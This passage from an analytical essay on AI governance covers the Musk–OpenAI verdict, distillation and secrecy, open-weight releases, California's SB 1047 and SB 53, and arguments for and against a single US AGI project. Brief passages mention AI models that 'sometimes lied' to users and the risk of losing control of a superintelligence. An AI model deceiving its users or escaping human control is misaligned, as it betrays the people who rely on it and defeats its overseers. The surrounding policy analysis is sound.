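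On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, all before the GPT-4 report. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, jurors were instructed on the verdict form to stop once they found a claim out of time, so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft remained open, though the judge doubted them because of the "fierce competition" in AI, and in July she appointed a mediator. A separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies, over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, is due for trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

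### Distillation as a reason for secrecy

A developer that hides its weights and methods can still lose much of their value to distillation, because anyone who buys access to its model can use the answers to train a rival model. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful for this. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. It hid the raw reasoning from users and cited competitive advantage as one factor in that decision.

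Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that developers cannot tolerate distillation for long, because they would have to recover all their research costs in the six months or so before a copy arrives. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would have to earn about $170 million a month above its running costs to break even in that time.

In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also acknowledged that laboratories commonly and legitimately use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models.

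Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, which quotes the accusation, accepts that the problem is real but points out that everyone except the frontier laboratories benefits from ignoring it, since open models come without those laboratories' mark-up. It also identifies a less obvious motive. The frontier laboratories are short of chips, and worse open models would reduce other companies' demand for chips, so the laboratories could get more compute on better terms. Leicht reports that many laboratory employees think better monitoring and usage rules would deal with distillation, making broad limits on access unnecessary. The complaint also invites the retort that AI companies trained their own models on a great deal of text whose owners had not agreed to it.

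Distillation can also be a safety problem, because a copy may acquire the original's ability to attack software but not its safeguards. But Anthropic's conduct in June 2026 suggests that it thought about copying differently from other dangers. Its new public model, Fable 5, passed risky requests to a weaker model. It notified users when the request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but not when it suspected distillation, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Secrecy makes a safeguard harder for copiers to work around, but it does the same for hackers, and Anthropic was willing to notify them. AI researchers protested that the company was hampering open-source work and misleading its users. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible two days after the release.

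### Why followers publish

OpenAI was most open when it was trying to catch up with Google. Other companies that were behind have also published their models, usually because they expected to earn money from something else or had little lead to protect.

Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023. It earns its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving a model away, and doing so put pressure on the prices OpenAI and others could charge. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business. A year later he said Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. Stratechery argued that this was a commercial mistake, because Meta has no cloud customers competing for its chips and an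 open Muse would have hurt the frontier laboratories far more than it hurt Meta.

Meta closed its models when Muse Spark was competitive but not the best available, so a company's position in the race can't fully explain why it closes its models. Meta had just rebuilt its AI division at great expense and may have wanted to keep the option of charging for the result, or Zuckerberg may have meant what he said about safety. Another possibility, suggested by Karpathy's 2018 warning, is that a follower that publishes original research mostly helps richer rivals.

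Chinese developers have stronger reasons to publish. A foreign company that would hesitate to send its data to China can run an open-weight model on its own machines. The user also supplies the chips, which Chinese firms find hard to get. The Stimson Center adds that people in poorer countries can cheaply adapt open models to local needs, and that China gains influence when they choose Chinese ones. The Chinese state benefits from openness much as Washington might benefit from control, because each wants other countries to depend on its technology.

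Pressure from these models seems to have affected OpenAI. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, Altman wrote that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In August it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI had first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. That test fits the safety explanation. The timing of the release fits the competitive explanation, since good open models were already available and OpenAI kept its strongest models closed.

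### How long secrecy can work

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by the Stimson Center, estimates that open models were six to nine months behind the frontier in mid-2026. Leicht gives the same range for fast followers such as DeepSeek. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, so with that lag, an open model with similar abilities would appear between October 2026 and January 2027.

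A delay of this length can be useful if people use it to fix vulnerabilities. Software companies can repair many flaws in six months, which was Anthropic's stated plan for Mythos. The Stimson Center objects that governments and companies spend too much of that time controlling access and too little making repairs. Secrecy can also fail much sooner. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them after 12 days.

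The estimated lag could be too long or too short for a particular danger, because an open model may catch up in hacking sooner or later than in general ability. The estimate also compares only models that outsiders can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. If followers owe part of their speed to distillation, a developer that restricts access to its best model deprives them of outputs to train on and may keep its lead for longer.

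Bostrom hoped that a leader with a long head start would use it for safety work. Open models lag the leader by six to nine months, but closed rivals can be much closer. Leicht notes that OpenAI soon had a cybersecurity model reportedly similar to Mythos. A developer that paused for half a year would therefore probably lose its lead to another closed laboratory well before an open model caught up.

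## Licensing from Altman's 2023 testimony to California's laws

Secrecy gives a developer a lead of a few months. A law that stopped rivals from building a model without permission could protect that lead for much longer. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a law of roughly this kind, and critics accused him and other AI executives of trying to shut out competitors. California's legislature passed two AI safety bills over the next two years. AI companies' reactions to those bills are better evidence of what they wanted than their general statements about regulation.

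### What would have needed a licence

Altman testified on 16 May 2023. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, he wanted a new agency to license only AI projects above a set level of capability, with the power to revoke a licence. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he made a softer request for "licensing or registration requirements", which could let developers register without waiting for permission. He also wanted companies to test their models before release and publish the results. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters that Altman was "night and day" compared with other chief executives.

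Less than two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described what such a system might look like. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They argued that frontier models should be treated differently from other software because developers may not discover a dangerous ability until after release, cannot reliably stop users from misusing a model, and cannot take it back once copies have spread. Fines come too late when the harm is large enough, so a regulator might need to give permission beforehand.

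A licence to deploy a model would work like drug approval, with the developer showing test results before selling the model widely. Licences to develop something are rarer. As examples, Anderljung and colleagues cited experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate to fly, and dangerous pathogens, whose holders must register with the US government and accept inspections. They thought AI might need development licences too, partly because someone could steal a model before its release. To get one, a developer might have to show good security and assess the risks before training.

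They thought that licensing was justified only for the most dangerous work and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also raised the main objections to their own idea, which were that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them and that regulators who relied on those companies for expertise could come to favour them. They suggested remedies including subsidies for smaller developers, action against abuses of market dominance and a waiting period before regulators could take jobs in the industry. A plan to exclude rivals would probably not include such precautions, although legislators could easily drop them when drafting a bill.

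A developer has to know whether it needs a licence before there is any model to evaluate, and this problem shaped the laws that followed. Because developers know roughly how much compute they will use, Anderljung and colleagues suggested compute as an initial test. They acknowledged that this test was crude, since better data or algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute.

### The charge of capture

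Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists theory to AI regulation in a June 2023 essay. He argued that company leaders would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open source (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He considered the Baptists naive and, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), expected the bootleggers to win. On a podcast, he said the barrier would keep out anyone without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" (Fortune, 2023).

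Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a similar accusation that October, saying that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open source, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, Futurism reported. He accused Anthropic again after it described a cyberattack carried out largely by AI and a US senator called for tougher rules (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*).

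These critics had interests too. Licensing could have hurt the start-ups that Andreessen's firm funds, and Meta was giving its models away. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, and their examples include statements by Andreessen and LeCun.

The charge is that executives exaggerate the danger and want rules to keep rivals out. The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist, examined the claim of exaggeration in December 2024. If talk of extinction were good for business, the heads of the biggest technology companies should have encouraged it, but Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang all played it down. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and he spoke of extinction less as the company grew.

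This argument fits some companies better than others. Nvidia sells chips to every developer, so it would lose customers if a licensing law kept start-ups out. Huang therefore had good reason to sound relaxed. The journalist also told a reader that OpenAI had probably gained more than anyone from the hype. But Altman's early statement suggests that he didn't invent the fear to protect a product.

The claim about keeping rivals out is easier to test, because a company with that aim can be expected to support rules that heavily burden small competitors and to oppose exemptions for them.

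### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. Developers would have judged their own models without needing official permission, so it wasn't a licensing bill. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on extra data, would have a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

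The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down and publish a redacted safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and could not release it if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. The bill also required a yearly independent audit from 2026, a report of any safety incident within 72 hours and protection for whistleblowers.

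If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the compute used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the detailed regulations. One seat was for the AI industry and another for the open-source community, but nobody with a financial interest in a regulated company could serve.

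Several amendments had narrowed the bill. An early version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well. As training became cheaper, that wording could have applied to small companies within a few years. The $100 million minimum exempted them. Legislators also replaced a planned new regulator with the board and, as Anthropic had asked, limited penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm.

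The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Musk, who owned a frontier developer, said California should probably pass it. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Andreessen had suspected OpenAI of wanting a cartel, but his firm opposed the bill too.

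Ng's worry about open source had some basis in the bill's text. A developer had to take reasonable care that versions of its model that other people had modified cheaply would not cause critical harm. That was harder for Meta, which let people download its models, than for OpenAI, which could cut off its customers. The bill's supporters pointed out in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still publish covered models after testing them, and the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. Even so, publishing the weights carried more legal risk than selling access. Although the bill placed no duties on start-ups, those that relied on Meta's free models could have suffered if Meta had stopped publishing them.

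The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. Critics like Andreessen feared that regulation would burden small developers too heavily, but Newsom complained that this bill left out their models. A law that met his objection could have covered many companies that the $100 million threshold exempted.

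### What compliance costs a small firm and a large one

If complying with an AI law cost every developer $10 million a year, a firm with $20 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 billion would spend only 0.1 per cent. The large firm might even welcome the law, because its profits would rise if the loss of smaller rivals let it raise prices by slightly more than 0.1 per cent without losing sales.

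An exemption for small firms changes the result. The table adds a third firm and exempts any whose revenue is below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if every firm pays | Cost as a share of revenue with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption turns the smallest firm's severe disadvantage against the largest into a slight advantage, but the middle firm still pays about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. A company with $600 million in revenue is more likely to threaten the market leader than one with $20 million, so a threshold can protect start-ups and still hold back the leader's most serious challengers.

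What the threshold measures also matters. SB 1047 used the cost of training, so it would have covered a start-up that had raised enough for a $100 million training run but had not yet sold anything. A hypothetical $10 million compliance cost would have added a tenth to that company's compute costs. The real cost could have been much lower. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's requirements "not onerous".

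### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which relies mainly on disclosure. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

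The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. All of them must publish basic information about new frontier models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would therefore be exempt from the heavier duties, but SB 1047 would not have exempted it.

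SB 53 does not require annual independent audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it does not forbid releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The company had published a safety policy of this general kind since 2023 and already did much of what the law required. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's.

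### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI was already trying to weaken the draft EU AI Act when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing law in May 2023. In September 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. A high-risk label would have brought strict obligations under the draft act. Billy Perrigo reported the lobbying in Time in June 2023.

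Altman wanted licences for models above a capability threshold, and Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing existing models could be excessive. These positions are compatible, but together they suited OpenAI well, because it could ask for strict rules on future models that would not apply to its current products.

In May 2025 Altman told senators that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025), which contrasted this with his earlier call for a licensing agency. Several leading developers also wanted federal law to override state AI laws, even though Congress had not passed an adequate substitute. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to back candidates who opposed strict AI regulation.

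Companies can also influence policy without lobbying on a particular bill. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

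| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with policymakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories, which can shape what they study |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
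| Status | 7 | Suggesting that only people who build AI understand its risks |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles or co-hosting media events |

Most of the experts feared that this influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two doubted it. One said AI companies had not yet made enough commercial progress for that to be a goal, and the other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer said a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors have to pay for them too. This explanation fits Anthropic's support for SB 53.

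Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and the counts measure how often interviewees mentioned a channel rather than how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The interviews took place before most of the fight over SB 1047. The remark about commercial progress is now out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic have become large businesses.

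### Did the leading firms want a barrier?

From 2023 to 2025 the largest developers mostly lobbied for less regulation, which doesn't fit Andreessen's claim that companies were trying to build a cartel. But their opposition to SB 1047 is weaker evidence against him than it may seem. The bill spared small rivals and put the costs on the biggest spenders, so Stigler would also have expected those companies to oppose it.

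Lobbying over thresholds is more revealing, because a company that wanted a barrier to smaller competitors would ask for a threshold low enough to cover them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that industry in Europe instead tried to raise the compute threshold so that the rules for advanced models would cover fewer models.

The record better fits the view that companies capture regulation by keeping the rules weak. Altman won praise from a powerful senator by asking for regulation in general, and his company then opposed the most demanding bill that reached a governor's desk. Wei and colleagues observe that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Someone can want federal licensing and sincerely think a state bill is badly designed, so this pattern doesn't prove bad faith. Whatever the motive, the result was that developers in California still decided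 for themselves at the end of 2025 whether a model was safe enough to release.

Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 and leaned towards supporting SB 1047 after helping to weaken it, although both bills would have cost the company money and spared most start-ups. Its support may still have been partly strategic.

The companies' position changed again in 2026. In July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the field's leaders as lobbying hardest for regulation, and Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill. Axios warned that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Certification would then be the barrier Andreessen described in 2023, unless the law exempts smaller developers.

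## Proposals for a single American AGI project

Even a demanding certification system would leave several companies building frontier models. Some people want the United States to put AGI development into one national project instead, much as the 1946 Act did with atomic energy. Some of them want to build AGI before China does, while others think private companies are too careless or too vulnerable to theft to build it. A project designed to beat China would need different rules from one designed to prevent an accident.

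### Who wants a national project

In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to act late and then suddenly, as they had in March 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP in response to the pandemic. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He thought AI companies, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with a relationship like the one Boeing or Lockheed Martin has with the Pentagon, and did not expect the army to take over the laboratories.

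Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of a single AGI project. He called this a prediction rather than a recommendation, but he also argued that it was the only sane option. He doubted that any private company could keep Chinese spies from stealing a superintelligent model. He thought such a model would be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that an elected government, not a chief executive, should command it. He also expected competing companies to rush through the most dangerous period, when somebody might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests were ambiguous, just as intelligence reports suggested that China was catching up. He wasn't confident that a government would decide well, but he trusted start-ups less.

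His plan would benefit the companies inside the project. He expected that, once the danger had passed, they would develop civilian uses privately, as Boeing did when it used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. But he expected researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, took up the idea. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) puts a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI at the top of its ten key recommendations. The Commission defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. It wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest federal priority,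 which obliges suppliers to fill the rated orders first.

Taken literally, the recommendation describes a subsidised race that several companies could enter, not a centralised project. It does not mention merging laboratories, stopping anyone else from training AGI, or safety. The companies that entered would gain contracts and priority access to chips without accepting any new limit. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. But all 12 members voted for the report, and their fear of China is plain throughout.

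Some safety advocates favour government control because they want fewer developers and think a government may be more patient than a company that needs revenue. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether centralising is wise but describes what a cautious project would need. Its leaders would have to be willing to abandon the race if they could not make the technology safe. Leaders and technical staff could both trigger an emergency pause, and Congress would empower a board of technical experts to block the training of a new model. The Commission's programme would have none of these safeguards.

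### The Genesis Mission

By May 2026 the political half of Aschenbrenner's forecast had not come true. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that most of the technical predictions he checked were right or on course, but that the laboratories had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars. He called the verdict provisional because some deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028.

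Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, the Department of Energy is building a computing platform where scientists can train models on federal data and use AI agents to run experiments in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Official descriptions make it sound more like a national AGI project than it is. The order, published as the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes the aim as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". But the order does not merge any laboratories or forbid anyone to train a model.

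The Genesis Mission has also been promised less money than Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI by 2023. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

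Ownership of the results is the clearest contrast with 1946, when Congress abolished patents on atomic weapons. Genesis teams typically keep their inventions and give the government a right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Genesis depends on the frontier companies as suppliers, so for now it is another customer for them and neither competes with them nor controls them.

### How a government could centralise development

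A president who wanted a single project might not need to nationalise anything. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. It also lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to that effort. If the government used these powers to claim most of the computing capacity suitable for frontier training, nobody outside its project would have enough chips to train a competitive model, even though no law would forbid it.

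Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act could authorise this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in 2026, but that dispute was about the military's use of a single company's models.

A government that seized the companies' compute would also interrupt services that businesses across the economy depend on, because the companies need much of that compute to serve existing customers. Claiming only newly made chips would be less disruptive, but it would leave the companies with the data centres they already have. Neither measure would reach data centres abroad.

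A voluntary merger would avoid a fight over emergency powers, but the companies would probably need protection from antitrust law, which exists to prevent such mergers. They might accept government supervision in return for lawful freedom from competition, a better deal than any licensing system could offer them.

Aschenbrenner considers some kind of government project inevitable. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought disagree that centralisation has to follow. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but they need not reduce it to one. If it cost $100 billion to develop AGI and customers would pay $250 billion for it, two developers that split the market evenly would earn $125 billion each and still make a profit. A leader might also pull away from everyone else by using its AI to speed up its own research. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting that lead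 by making the company sell its rivals the weights of somewhat weaker models, trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. (Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as hardware.)

### One project or several

In a December 2024 paper that they called a rough research note, Hadshar and Davidson compared having one Western AGI project with having several. They considered how each arrangement would affect the race to develop AGI, the risk of theft and the concentration of power.

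A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, although teams inside it might still compete. Regulation might also slow a race between several projects. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expected one project to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals have reason to expose one another's failures and publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

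The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all of America's compute could extend its lead, and a country with a long lead has more room to slow down when the technology becomes dangerous. But China might centralise in response, and more efficiently. Bureaucracy or the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and China might try to hold it back by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even if the lead grew, politicians who had created the project to beat China might find it hard to justify a pause.

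Centralising would have similarly offsetting effects on security against theft. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would attack it earlier and with more resources. A very large project might also employ so many people in so many buildings that it had more weak points than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson concluded that a single project's model weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder. They thought centralising was more likely to stop terrorists and weaker states than to stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive.

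Hadshar and Davidson also expected a single project to concentrate power, though they were unsure by how much. It would have more resources than any one of several competing projects, and no rivals to expose its wrongdoing or push it to sell its best systems to the public, so everyone else would fall further behind it. It would also probably be closer to the White House, since a president can supervise one project more closely than five. This would make it easier to stage a coup or to abuse power in less dramatic ways.

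Their tentative verdict against centralising follows from this pattern. They expected concentrated power to do serious harm and saw no benefit large or certain enough to outweigh it. They acknowledged that they could be wrong if it is impossible to secure more than one project, if regulation fails to slow the companies, or if China has too few chips to respond. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks it is 50 per cent could agree with them about every effect of centralising and still prefer one project.

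Critics focused on that last point when the note appeared on discussion forums. Concentrated human power is a serious worry only if humans keep control of AI, so a reader who expects humans to lose control will care more about preventing that. On security, critics replied that a thief needs to rob only the weakest project. One gave an invented example in which a thief has a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single project but only a 33 per cent chance with each of three. The chance that at least one of the three is robbed is then about 70 per cent. The comparison assumes that the three defences fail independently and that a model stolen from any of the three is about as valuable as the single project's.

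Other critics doubted that customers would reward safety, because people, including some of the critics, had switched to more capable models that sometimes lied to them. This is a good reason to expect less from competition, but it does not show that a government project would produce more honest models. In the same discussion, a defender of multiple projects still thought two were probably better than one, but also probably better than six, which implies support for a good deal of consolidation.

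Some critics accepted the general case for a single project but expected President Trump to appoint someone to run it who would ignore the dangers. One critic argued that the main benefit would be delay, saying that nuclear fusion advanced quickly in the 1960s, when there were many projects, and became very slow after funders settled on one approach. Another participant replied that fusion had needed better magnets and materials, and that centralisation may have resulted from the difficulty rather than caused it. If centralising AGI development does slow it, the project might be safer but would lose the race it was created to win.

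### How the number of projects affects the risk

The critics' most general argument is that each additional project adds another chance of catastrophe. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one catastrophe is enough to ruin everything, the probability that five projects all avoid it is 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. The total risk is then about 22.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single project.

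The weak assumption is that the projects would fail independently. AI companies train their models in similar ways, read the same research and hire one another's staff. A flaw in a method they all use could cause all five projects to fail at once, and having only one project would not protect against it.

The table splits each project's 5 per cent risk into a shared part and a part that comes from its own mistakes. It then shows how much extra risk of misuse a single project would have to carry, compared with five projects, to be as dangerous as the five. It treats misuse as equally bad as an accident and independent of it.

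| Risk from a shared flaw | Total risk with one project | Total risk with five projects | Added misuse risk that cancels the advantage of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| 4% | 5% | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

If the projects share no flaw, a single project that also had an 18.5 per cent chance of misusing its power would avoid both disasters with probability 0.95 × 0.815, or about 0.774, the same as five projects. If four-fifths of the risk is shared, an added misuse risk of only 4.1 per cent would make the two options equally safe. For someone who thinks a dictatorship would be half as bad as an AI catastrophe, the figures in the last column roughly double.

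Nobody knows the true values, but the table shows what the two sides need to argue about. A supporter of a single project has to believe that the five companies would make substantially different mistakes, or that a single project would be safer than each of them because it could take its time. For example, if ending the race cut the project's risk from 5 to 3 per cent, it would be safer even if all of the risk came from a flaw shared by everyone. An opponent can answer that a secretive project with no rivals might be more careless, with a risk of, say, 8 per cent.

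Several projects also have more chances than one to discover how to make advanced AI safe. If each of five projects had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a single project. Defenders of multiple projects similarly argued that one responsible laboratory could make the rest safe by sharing its method, or by showing regulators that safe development was affordable.

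A discovery by one project helps only if the others learn about it in time and adopt it, and a company might not want to give rivals something so valuable. But an uncontrolled AI could do damage without anyone's agreement. The gamble argument therefore probably gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful, while the case for many attempts is better when companies can still recover from their mistakes.

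### The Manhattan Trap

The arguments above mostly assume that the United States should try to build AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) challenges this assumption by arguing against a race to superintelligence from the same premises as people who favour one. Those premises are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival.

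If both are true, China would have to see an American project as a threat to its existence, because superintelligence might let the United States disable China's nuclear deterrent. China could try to steal the technology or attack the data centres before the project was finished. Better security would make theft less likely but give China more reason to attack. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be very close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety work.

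Even if the United States avoided a war during the race, losing control of an AI able to overwhelm every other military would be disastrous. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI could gain such an advantage only by improving very quickly, since rivals would have time to respond to gradual progress. Rapid improvement would leave researchers little time to test their controls. If they did keep control, the few people in command would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, so a race meant to defend democracy could end democracy in the United States.

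Katzke and Futerman think the choice of whether to race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. People who accept the dangers described above may still think a race is unavoidable if they see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

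Let *q* be the probability that the other country holds back. With these numbers, restraint is worth 10*q* points on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1. Restraint is better whenever *q* is greater than 1/9, about 11 per cent, so inspectors would not need to be close to certain that the other side was complying.

The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to racing alone. If a leader thinks winning alone is worth 8, the trust required rises to one-third. At 9.5 it is two-thirds, and above 10 the leader will race even if certain that the other country won't, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The argument will therefore persuade only leaders who believe that winning would be dangerous for the winner too. An official who is confident that engineers can control superintelligence, and that Americans can be trusted with it, would value racing alone highly and would not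 see the race as a trap.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a country might race despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will choose to build. A treaty with good inspections could reverse that choice by reducing the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

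They are optimistic about inspections, because a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. A more immediate problem is that companies use data centres of the same size for ordinary commercial models.

The trap does not depend on the number of American projects. Five private companies racing to superintelligence with government encouragement could alarm China almost as much as one official project. A centralised project would make American intentions more obvious, but it would also give the president a single place to stop the work. That would make a promise of restraint easier to keep. The argument is therefore a strong objection to the Commission's race but a much weaker one to the cautious project Hastings-Woodhouse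 describes.

### A project that builds only base models

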